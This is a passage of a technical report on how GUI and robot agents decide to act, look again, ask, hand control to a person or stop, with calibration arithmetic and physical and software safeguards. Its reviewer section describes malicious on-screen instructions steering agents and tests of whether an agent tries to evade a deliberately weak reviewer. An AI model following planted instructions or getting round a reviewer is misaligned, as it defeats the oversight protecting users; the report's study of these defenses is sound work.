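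This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 47.1% to 60.2%. The starting figure is low, since *GroundingPI* measured 56.9% for the same model. A fairer comparison is with the 55.7% scored by a version that Zhang and colleagues trained to answer in one step, without having to learn when to refuse. By that comparison, looking again added about 4.5 points. The model that could look again did so more often when the target was small, where a closer view should help most.

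A second look can reduce accuracy if the model hasn't been trained for it. Qwen3-VL-8B lost accuracy when it followed the same steps untrained, because it changed answers that had been right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro improved without training. The risk grows as a model gets more accurate, because it has more right answers to change. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a second look corrects half of its errors but makes 3% of its right answers wrong. The model gains 2.5 percentage points and loses 2.85, so its accuracy falls slightly.

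The detailed patch also comes from the original screenshot, so it cannot show that the page has moved since. The agent needs a new image to catch a stale-view error. Looking again is more useful than asking when the agent can't make out the picture, but if it doesn't know what the user wants, it does better to ask. For example, looking again won't show which of two identical Remove buttons the user means.

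### Asking when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a rule for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists four possible next steps, and a program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction sets a threshold using 400 example situations with known answers, and the program discards every option below it. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the user to choose.

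Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, the user says "place the bowl in the microwave", and the threshold for keeping an option is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

Ren and colleagues tested the rule on an arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

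| Test | Target success | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question | Task completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

The robots chose the right plan about as often as intended, but they asked for help in most trials. In the kitchen, the robot failed to complete some tasks after choosing the right plan. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot has a correct description of the objects around it, can carry out the chosen step and receives a correct answer from the user. KnowNo can therefore prevent a wrong-target error caused by an ambiguous instruction, but not an offset error in the reach.

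The threshold also doesn't depend on how much harm an error could cause, so the same 15% error rate applies to dropping an apple in the wrong bin and to microwaving a metal bowl. A much stricter target would need more data. With N examples, conformal prediction cannot exclude any option at an error rate below 1 ÷ (N + 1), which is about 0.25% for 400 examples. An error rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples. With fewer, every option remains, so the robot asks every time.

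### Handing over control

Sometimes the robot knows what the user wants but can't do it, so asking a question doesn't help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) added a response for this case in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their policy proposes ten movements, another model predicts the result of each, and Gemini describes the results in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and it can also choose "none of the above".

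Conformal prediction again determines which options remain. If only one movement remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer the arm, and a small added network learns from the corrections.

The method depends on the model detecting ambiguous instructions. In one example, the user wants a block put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model asked directly will usually choose that hole, although the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by having the model first list what the user might mean. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the model underconfident instead, and in some tests the robot asked almost every time.

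In a test of the system, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. The results below are for 20 ambiguous instructions.

| System | Correct action | Wrong action | Justified request for help | Unnecessary request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without calibration | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The same after training on corrections | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

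Calibration and questions cut wrong actions from eight to two. Training on the corrections then raised the success rate but also doubled wrong actions from two to four, because the robot no longer asked for help. If a request for help scores one penalty point and a wrong action scores ten, the total penalty rose from 25 to 40. With only 20 trials, the increase in wrong actions could be chance, but it shows why a developer should count them separately instead of relying on the success rate, which improved.

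The system needed less human effort than the alternatives. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they watched the robot and decided for themselves when to step in. But Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of intervention, which would greatly understate the effort for someone who answers with a switch.

They also assumed that the predicted results and their descriptions were correct. A description such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole" wouldn't reveal a 5 mm offset.

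### Instructions that nobody could carry out

When a user mistakenly asks for something impossible, the agent should stop and explain the problem. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests this by altering instructions from existing collections of Android tasks. Some contradict themselves, such as an instruction to save a file by clicking delete. Others don't match the screen, such as an instruction to click the red button when every button is blue. An agent that obeys the second kind makes a missing-target error.

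On average, the agents succeeded on more than 70% of the possible tasks but stopped on fewer than 10% of the impossible ones. Huang and colleagues then prompted the agents to check whether the instruction was feasible before acting.

| Agent | Possible tasks done correctly | Stopped when the instruction contradicted itself | Stopped when it didn't match the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
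| GPT-5 with the prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with the prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

The prompt takes almost no effort to add and helped these three models greatly, though they still acted on about half of the impossible instructions. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their written reasoning and clicked anyway. ConflictGuard, the team's own method, addresses this by changing the model's internal activity. When it detects a pattern that distinguishes impossible instructions from possible ones, it shifts the activity towards stopping. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use it. Newer models may stop more often without help.

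The benchmark counts stopping as the only correct response to an impossible instruction. But on a live screen, a missing button may just be inside a closed menu, so an agent that has learned to stop at the first mismatch could give up too early. It should first try harmless ways to reveal the target, such as scrolling, and report a problem only if they fail.

Agents can learn to refuse instructions that have no valid target without becoming less accurate on ordinary targets. On the OSWorld-G benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter LookAgain model correctly refused 57.4% of such instructions, while three other models of similar size refused none. It also found more of the ordinary targets than they did.

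### When stopping is dangerous

Yuan and colleagues point out that an uncertain robot should not always stop. A robot arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil leaves the oil over whoever is nearby. A feeding robot that freezes during a spasm may leave a rigid utensil in the user's mouth. A computer-use agent that stops after cancelling a patient's old prescription but before entering the new one leaves the patient with no prescription.

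Stopping can also cause harm, so the same expected-harm rule applies to it. Suppose a self-driving wheelchair is halfway across a road and unsure where the kerb ramp is. If it goes on slowly, it has a 5% chance of hitting the kerb, which would do 10 units of harm. If it stops, it has a 1% chance of being in a collision with a car, which would do 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.5 units for going on and 10 for stopping, so the wheelchair should go on slowly.

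Locating the ramp before leaving the pavement would have been better. In general, the agent should resolve its uncertainty before it starts anything it can't safely leave half done. For uncertainty that arises later, the developer can prepare a safer response than freezing, such as lowering the pan onto the stove. But that response may also depend on a location, as the Cruise taxi's pull-over did.

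### A threshold for clicks

To apply the cost rule, a developer needs evidence that the clicks an agent makes without asking are wrong less often than the limit allows. *SafeGround* describes how to get this evidence from sampled clicks.

A program divides the screen into patches 14 pixels across, counts how many of the model's ten sampled clicks fall in each, and joins neighbouring patches into regions. If p₁ is the share of the leading region, p₂ the share of the next, and so on, then

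uncertainty = 0.6 × (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …) + 0.2 × entropy ÷ ln(number of regions) + 0.2 × p₂ ÷ p₁

If seven clicks land in one patch and three in another, the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.51.

This score can hide a dangerous minority of clicks because the program ignores any patch with less than 30% as many clicks as the fullest one. If eight of ten clicks land in one patch on Save and two land in another on Delete All, the program ignores the two. A separate rule for single regions then gives an uncertainty of about 0.04. In the experiments, the agent's actual click was a random choice from the ten, so it would click Delete All one time in five despite the low score. Always clicking in the leading region would avoid this.

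To set the threshold, the developer runs the model on held-out clicks with known targets. For each possible threshold, a program counts the accepted clicks and the errors among them, then calculates the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. It chooses the loosest threshold for which this upper bound is within the permitted risk level.

In the best-known result, a model called Holo1.5-7B made the clicks with the lowest uncertainty and passed the rest to Gemini 3 Pro. Together they hit 58.66% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, compared with 52.41% for Holo alone and 53.28% for Gemini alone. But the risk level was 0.34, so up to 34% of the clicks Holo made could be wrong. That is 340 times the 0.1% limit in the first example, and far too loose for a payment or a deletion.

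The guarantee doesn't cover the clicks passed to Gemini either. A more accurate model would allow a lower risk level, but before an irreversible action, passing the uncertain clicks to a person makes more sense.

### Searching until a threshold passes

SafeGround's 95% confidence is valid for a single threshold fixed in advance. Its published procedure instead tries the score of every calibration click as a threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, which gives bad thresholds more chances to pass by luck.

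Suppose the true error rate is just above 34% at every threshold, so that none should pass. A threshold that accepts eight clicks passes if all eight are correct, which happens 3.6% of the time. A threshold that accepts 12 clicks passes if at most one is wrong. The chance that at least one of these two thresholds passes is 6.4%, above the permitted 5%. Trying every threshold that accepts up to 21 clicks raises the chance to 8.9%, and more attempts raise it further, so the guarantee doesn't hold for a threshold chosen by this search.

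*Learn then Test* (2021), which SafeGround otherwise follows, offers two valid ways to search the thresholds. One divides the 5% among them, which makes each test stricter. The other fixes their order in advance and stops at the first failure. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses a fixed order to avoid the penalty for multiple tests, and *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proves that this approach works.

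SafeGround's procedure continues after a failure, so the main correction is to make it stop there. The search must also start at a threshold that accepts a reasonable number of clicks, because one correct click is too little evidence to pass any useful limit. The developer must choose that starting threshold without looking at which clicks were correct.

The fault may have little effect in practice. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate on new clicks stayed within the permitted limit for every model. Individual splits could still have exceeded that limit, though, and a developer will usually calibrate only once.

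### A threshold for robot movements

Some robot systems generate several candidate movements and execute the best one, but all of the candidates may be bad. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of executing none. In simulated tests on OpenVLA-OFT, with eight candidates for each decision, 8.6% of executed movements broke a safety limit without BOKBO, nearly always a limit on contact force. BOKBO reduced this to 3.1%, at 80% coverage.

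Most of the improvement came from BOKBO's score. To produce it, a small network predicts violations from the camera images, the arm's position, the proposed movement and the task. An ordinary threshold on the same kind of score reduced violations to 3.4% at 79% coverage, but it offers no guarantee and its results varied more between data splits.

Disagreement among the candidates was useless as a warning of violations when Singh and colleagues created the candidates by adding random noise to one movement. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost no correlation with violations, so it mostly measured the added noise. It gave some information about violations when the candidates came from the policy's own token probabilities. SafeGround's clicks also come from the model's own probabilities, which may be why their spread is informative.

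The choice of force limit changed the results more than the choice of score. With a single limit of 50 newtons, 45% of candidate movements counted as violations, about five times as many as with a separate limit for each task. Human demonstrators exceeded 50 newtons in 92% of their attempts to handle the butter. Singh and colleagues therefore based each task's limit on the forces in its demonstrations.

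That removes many false alarms, but a force that is normal for the task may not be safe for a person. The limit for butter is 260 newtons, roughly the weight of 26 kilograms and above the 200-newton limit in SafeVLA-Bench.

### Harmful actions as a share of what

BOKBO's paper claims that its rule limits the rate of violations among executed movements. The rule actually limits the share of all decisions in which the robot both executes a movement and breaks a limit. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) defines coverage and the risk among accepted cases separately, and the connection here is

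violation rate among executed movements = share of all decisions executed with a violation ÷ coverage

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 decisions, executes 200 of them and breaks a limit in 50 of those 200. Violations make up 5% of all decisions but 25% of the executed movements. This robot would meet a rule that permits violations in 5% of all decisions, so the paper's claim doesn't follow from its rule. The paper's proof uses a standard argument that, as Yu and Liu explain, bounds the average loss over all cases.

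The difference was small in BOKBO's experiments because coverage was high. At 80% coverage, a limit of 5% of all decisions allows up to 6.25% of executed movements, and the measured rate was 3.1%. The difference would be larger on a harder task where the robot abstained more often.

Yu and Liu avoid the problem with a different sum. They count each abstention as 0, each harmful action as 1 − α and each harmless action as −α, where α is the permitted rate of harm among executed actions. If the average is reliably below zero, the harm rate is below α. For the robot above, with α at 5%, the sum is 50 × 0.95 − 150 × 0.05 = 40, which is above zero, so the robot fails. Their method also allows a search over a fixed list of thresholds and provides a lower bound on coverage. They tested it only on image recognition, and a simpler method did better on one of their datasets.

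BOKBO's protection also depends on new cases resembling those used to train and calibrate it. When Singh and colleagues increased the noise beyond the calibrated range, violations rose to 8.7% of executed movements. For a bottle of ketchup that the predictor had not seen in training, the violation rate was 9.4%. Setting a separate threshold for each task made the results more reliable on the hardest tasks but reduced coverage from 80% to 74%.

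### How many clean cases are enough

Even a correct procedure needs enough data. The 3/n rule used earlier for feeding robots gives a rough figure. More exactly, n accepted cases without an error rule out an error rate of r or more, at 95% confidence, when

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a rate below 1%, that takes 299 cases, and for a rate below 0.1%, it takes 2,995.

| Result | Error rate to rule out | Accepted cases needed |
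|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1% or more | 299 |
| One error | 1% or more | 473 |
| No errors | 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| No errors, with the 5% divided among 20 thresholds | 0.1% or more | 5,989 |

SafeGround used a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro for calibration, or about 316 clicks. Even if the model had accepted all of them and made no errors, the calibration data would only have shown that its error rate was below about 0.94%.

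Only accepted cases count towards the 2,995, so an agent with 80% coverage needs 3,744 cases in total. Labelling that many is practical. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step examples in an hour and a half, and at that speed 3,744 would take about 14 hours.

The agent is less likely to get through that many cases without an error. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would pass the test only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would pass about 74% of the time. The developer also has to repeat the test when the model or the software it operates changes enough that the old cases no longer resemble the new ones.

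Until an agent has passed such a test, a person should take the final step of any action that could cause serious harm, however confident the agent is.

### Choosing a response

An agent can work down this table and use the first row that applies.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| An action is under way and stopping would be dangerous | Continue slowly or use a prepared safe movement, whichever has the lower expected harm |
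| The scene may have changed since the last image | Take a new image and locate the target again |
| The target is not visible but may be hidden | Scroll, open a menu or move the camera, if that is harmless |
| The instruction contradicts itself, or the target is still missing | Stop and explain the problem |
| Several targets fit the instruction | Ask which one, and describe how they differ |
| The target is clear, but no available movement would do the task | Ask a person to take control |
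| The target is too small or blurred to identify | Look closer, and ask if the doubt remains |
| A mistake would be serious and irreversible, and no adequate test shows a low enough error rate | Prepare the action and leave the final step to a person |
| The expected harm is greater than the cost of a second look or a question | Choose whichever has the lower total cost, including the errors it leaves |
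| The expected harm is less than the cost of every alternative | Act |

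## Safeguards that do not rely on the agent's own confidence

An agent that is 99.9% sure of the wrong button will pass almost any confidence threshold. Calibrated thresholds like those in the previous section can make such cases rare, but they can't stop one when it happens. A check that ignores the agent's confidence can stop it, as long as the check doesn't make the same mistake. If an agent acts in the wrong place once in 100 actions and a separate check catches nine in ten of those errors, only one action in 1,000 is wrong and gets through. A check that runs the same model on the same image will probably catch far fewer errors.

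### Keeping the arm away from people

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2016. In one of its methods, sensors track how close a person is, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. The smallest permitted gap is the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula:

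Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The example below assumes an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second that takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.2 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Worked example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person can walk before the robot has stopped | 1,600 mm/s × 0.3 s | 480 mm |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 250 mm/s × 0.1 s | 25 mm |
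| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 250 mm/s × 0.2 s ÷ 2 | 25 mm |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Included in Zd for a depth camera | 0 mm |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's position | Measured | 150 mm |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Measured | 11 mm |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | Sum | 691 mm |

The person's possible movement makes up most of the total. The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when the system doesn't measure the person's speed, so each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 16 cm.

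The two uncertainty values come from Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*. They attached markers to a person and compared the markers' positions with estimates from a depth camera. The best method, which labels each body part in the image, was accurate to within 15 cm in depth at distances up to about 4 metres. Farther away, some errors exceeded half a metre. To find the robot's uncertainty, they compared the calculated position of the arm's tip with the manufacturer's model and found average errors of 7 to 11 mm along the three axes. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats the robot's uncertainty as negligible, at typically 0.1 mm. In Bricher and Müller's study, 0.1 mm is the arm's repeatability, meaning how closely it returns to the same point, not the accuracy of the position the software calculates.

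The formula doesn't include the position of the robot's target, so the distance protects a person even when the agent reaches for the wrong mug. But the sensors still have to locate the person. In certain poses, Bricher and Müller's system didn't detect the person at all, and an allowance of 15 cm can't make up for that.

Keeping this distance also slows the work. Bricher and Müller had a robot tighten three screws on an engine block while a person worked nearby. When the person came close, their system slowed the robot to a speed at which the contact forces would be tolerable if it hit them. The robot finished up to 35% faster than when it always moved at the slow speed, and over 15% faster than with a conventional laser scanner. They tested the system with one person on one task, and it isn't certified for safety.

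A gap of 69 cm also rules out handing someone a cup or feeding them. For tasks like these, the safeguard has to allow the robot to touch people but limit the force of contact.

### Limits on contact force

*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from Germany's statutory accident insurance organization, DGUV, lists the contact limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. The example reach earlier in the report ended in a slow press of 138 newtons. The table compares that force with the limits for a body part clamped between the robot and something else.

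| Body part | Limit when clamped | 138 N as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 212% |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 125% |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 106% |
| Hands, fingers and chest | 140 N | 99% |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 86% |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 63% |

The reach would be just within the force limit for a trapped hand, but another 0.2 mm of error would bring it to that limit. The same reach would press on a face with more than twice the permitted force. Except for those on the head and face, the limits double when the robot bumps a body part that can move away.

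The 200-newton limit in SafeVLA-Bench is higher than every clamping limit on DGUV's list except those for the back, shoulders, thighs and knees. A simulated robot can therefore pass that test with a force too high for most of the body.

A contact also has to stay within a pressure limit, which matters more for small or sharp tools. Applied over half a square centimetre, the 138 newtons would produce a pressure of 276 newtons per square centimetre, well above the limit of 190 to 200 for the back of the hand. The feeding robot's 1-newton threshold, applied through a fork tip of one square millimetre, gives 100 newtons per square centimetre, just under the limit of 110 for the face. The 3.5 newtons it might reach while stopping would raise the pressure to more than three times that limit. DGUV gives no acceptable value for the eyes or larynx because it requires designers to rule out contact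 with them.

Contact within the limits can still hurt. The pressure limits are set at the third quartile of pain thresholds measured in 100 people, so about three-quarters of them had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and aim to prevent even slight injuries. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, describe most of the limits in the specification as preliminary. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, researchers have since measured dynamic limits in impact tests and sent the results to the standards committees.

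A robot can enforce a force limit through its joints, using the relation

force = torque ÷ distance from the joint

*Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* reports a study in which the robot arm stopped at a joint torque of 25 newton-metres. The researchers positioned the arm so that it was extended 0.8 metres when closest to the participant, which limited the force to about 31 newtons. At 0.2 metres from the joint, the same torque would allow 125 newtons, almost twice the limit for the face.

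DGUV lets testers rely on a speed or force limit only if the robot enforces it as a safety function, with a control system built to a specified standard of reliability. Testers have to assume the highest speed and force that the safety functions allow, even if the VLA policy usually moves the robot gently.

Force limits don't make every object safe to handle. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether it is acceptable for a force-limited robot to work beside people while handling a knife. The answer depends on what the robot is holding and where it moves, as well as how hard it pushes.

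### Robots outside the industrial standards

ISO's main standard for industrial robots now includes most of ISO/TS 15066. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2:2025, puts the separation distance in a normative annex, which is mandatory for compliance, and the contact limits in an informative annex, which provides guidance. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task. ANSI reports that the United States has adopted the new edition as part of its own industrial robot standard.

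ISO (2025) does not cover many of the robots in this report. It excludes medical uses, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, and it assumes that the people nearby are working adults. The older specification, ISO (2016), has a similar restriction, although it notes that its safety principles can be useful for other robots. A designer of a feeding robot can therefore use the 65-newton limit as a reference, but can't assume it is safe for a frail user who can't pull away.

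A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots. The 2014 edition deals with mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist the user, and robots that carry people. It excludes robots that count as medical devices, so whether it applies to a feeding robot depends on how regulators classify the robot.

An ordinary robot arm can apply its brakes and cut its power, but a two-legged humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone. In 2025, ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. A separation distance for such a robot would need to allow for the length of its fall as well as its stopping distance.

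### Does the movement match the picture?

Distance and force limits restrict the arm but do not test whether the policy is working from good images. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that test to a VLA policy without retraining it. It uses the joint angles and recent commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in each camera image and how it should be moving, then compares this with the gripper's position and movement in the images. It also checks each image's time stamp and whether the picture has stopped changing while the arm is moving.

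ActFovea combines the results into a risk score that doesn't use the policy's confidence. Depending on the evidence, it leaves the action chunk alone, slows it down, shortens it so that the robot looks again sooner, or holds the arm still. If it can identify the fault, it may also correct the image and run the policy again. It checks the new chunk for sudden changes of direction, sideways drift and unusually large or small movements before executing it.

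Yu and colleagues tested π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 runs for each method and condition. They compared ActFovea with two simpler rules, one that always executes shorter chunks and one that holds the arm whenever the image is old or repeated.

| Disturbance | π0 alone | Shorter chunks | Hold on old images | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Commands drift off course | 83.1% | 89.9% | 84.9% | 90.1% |
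| Images arrive three frames late | 76.2% | 70.7% | 0% | 86.0% |
| A pattern covers part of each image | 49.3% | 32.4% | 48.5% | 90.3% |

The zero in the table is an extreme case of a nuisance stop. The robot could still complete most tasks with slightly late images, but the simple rule rejected every image as too old, so the robot never finished a task. Shorter chunks worked almost as well as ActFovea against drifting commands and are much simpler.

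ActFovea's largest gain, with the pattern, depends on the kind of obstruction. The pattern was fixed and semi-transparent, and it appeared only after the cameras had recorded some clean images. ActFovea could therefore estimate the pattern and subtract it:

clean image = (seen image − α × pattern) ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the pattern's share of the blend. For an opaque object such as a hand over the lens, α is 1, so the divisor is zero and the scene behind the object cannot be recovered.

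Yu and colleagues also froze the images permanently, the fault that caused many collisions in the camera study described earlier. π0 alone completed 3% of these runs. ActFovea completed none but stopped the arm in all 2,000, after an average of two more small actions. When the researchers switched off its ability to hold and stop, the robot made about 259 actions after the fault became detectable.

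A "timely safe failure" guarantees only that the arm has almost stopped moving, not that it has avoided a collision. The definition also affects the comparison. The rule that holds the arm in place when images are old kept it still for nearly all of the frozen period, but every run counted as an unprotected failure because the rule never formally ended the task.

ActFovea can catch some stale-view errors and some movements that drift off course. It can't detect when a robot reaches accurately for the wrong bowl, because the images, joint angles and commands are all consistent. All the tests were in simulation, with disturbances that the researchers designed.

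### Looking up the control before the click

On a computer, a program can often find out what a click will hit before the click happens. Browsers and operating systems keep a description of the controls on the screen for screen readers to use, and a program can use it to look up the control at a given point.

For this check, the agent has to give the control's name as well as its coordinates, such as "Save" at (512, 300). Just before the click, the program looks up the control at that point. If it finds a different control, such as "Don't Save", or none, it cancels the click and gives the agent a new screenshot. This can catch an offset error, a missing target and a pop-up that has just covered the button. Unlike a comparison of two screenshots, the check isn't affected by a blinking cursor or a clock. The screen can still change in the few milliseconds between the check and the click, so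 the program can instead tell the browser to press the named control directly.

The check works less well for wrong-target errors. If the agent is trying to click Save but mistakes the Send icon for it, the names won't match and the program will cancel the click. But if the agent has wrongly chosen Send as its target, the names will match and the click will go ahead. When two buttons are both named Remove, the program has to compare the text beside them, such as the last digits of the card. On a hospital system, it can compare the name at the top of the open record with the name in the doctor's original instruction, not with one supplied by the agent.

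Poor labels can cause the check to stop the agent even when its click is correct. For example, a developer may have named the Settings gear icon "button 42" or given it no name. Some programs and remote desktops draw the whole window as a single picture, so there are no labels to check. The agent then needs another safeguard, or a person has to make the consequential clicks.

### Confirmation and undo

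The same lookup can determine when to ask for confirmation. If this is left to the agent, a misclick can bypass the safeguard, because an agent trying to press Save has no reason to ask, even if its click is about to land on Delete. A program that identifies the control under the pointer can pause before any deletion, payment, message or signed order, whatever the agent intended. The wording of the question should also be based on that control, as in "Delete the folder Tax 2025?", since the agent would describe the action as saving a file.

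Confirmation fails when people approve from habit, which may be why, in the hospital trial, clicking to confirm worked less well than typing. Frequent questions about harmless actions would make habitual approval more likely, so few actions should need confirmation. An attentive user can also approve a wrong action if the question leaves out the detail that is wrong. For example, a user who is asked only "Sign this order?" can't tell from the question that the order is for Maria Johnson and not Maria Jones.

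Undo can reverse errors that no one predicted. Software can move deleted files to a recycle bin, save a copy of a document before the agent edits it, or hold an email for a minute before sending it. Someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and the agent may not, so the user needs a list of what the agent changed. Delaying an action can also do harm, as when software holds back an urgent prescription. Restoring a record or moving a robot arm back doesn't heal the injury if a patient has already taken the wrong drug or the gripper has already struck someone.

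### A separate reviewer

A second model can review each action before the agent carries it out. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called DeAction, described in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, that approves obviously suitable actions after a quick check. For the rest, it checks the screen for malicious instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts the result and compares that result with the user's request. If it rejects an action, it explains why, and the agent can propose a different one up to three times.

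On 2,264 recorded actions that people had labelled, the best version caught 76.8% of the 1,000 unsuitable ones, and 89.9% of its objections were correct. It missed 232 unsuitable actions and wrongly objected to about 86 (7%) of the suitable ones. Unsuitable actions are rarer in ordinary use. If they made up 2% of 1,000 actions, the same rates would give about 15 correct objections and 67 false ones. False objections interrupt the agent, not the user, so their main effect is delay.

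The results provide little evidence about misclicks. Ning and colleagues removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen, and over half of the unsuitable actions followed malicious instructions. To create unintended harm, they had a language model choose a harmful subgoal, such as deleting a file, and inserted the steps into a normal recording. Those steps resemble bad planning more than a misplaced click. Ning and colleagues also report that DeAction sometimes misunderstood actions given as coordinates, so it can misjudge where a click will land, as the agent can. Giving DeAction the name of the control under the pointer should help.

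In live tests, DeAction cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6%. On ordinary tasks, the task success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 26.0% to 30.7% with OpenAI's agent. On average, the review took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step. The screen can change during the review, so the control under the pointer has to be looked up afterward.

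OpenAI offers a similar safeguard called AutoReview. OpenAI measured its effect on an internal computer-use safety benchmark, where lower scores are better.

| Model | Without AutoReview | With AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

AutoReview lowered Sol's score by about 80% and Astra's by 25%. Astra did better without AutoReview than Sol did with it, so improving the agent helped more than adding a reviewer. The failures that remain in a stronger model may also be harder for a reviewer to recognize, though the scores alone can't show that.

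OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the scores don't measure how often these agents cause harm in normal use. The scores also don't separate misplaced clicks from harmful decisions. In another internal test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal by AutoReview, even when OpenAI had deliberately made AutoReview possible to evade. OpenAI warns that its safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

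### The right action on the wrong object

Suppose a care-home robot has to bring a resident a cup of pills but picks up the neighbour's cup. It keeps its distance from people, grips the cup gently, and its movements match what its cameras show. A reviewer can see that the robot is delivering pills, as instructed, but may have no way to tell the cups apart.

A barcode on the cup would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's view of the scene. After the grasp, an ordinary program could read the code and compare it with the resident's record, much as a nurse scans a wristband. The check would add a few seconds to each delivery, and a smudged label would sometimes stop the robot. It would also miss earlier errors, such as a computer-use agent entering the prescription in the wrong resident's record, because the cup and the record would still match.
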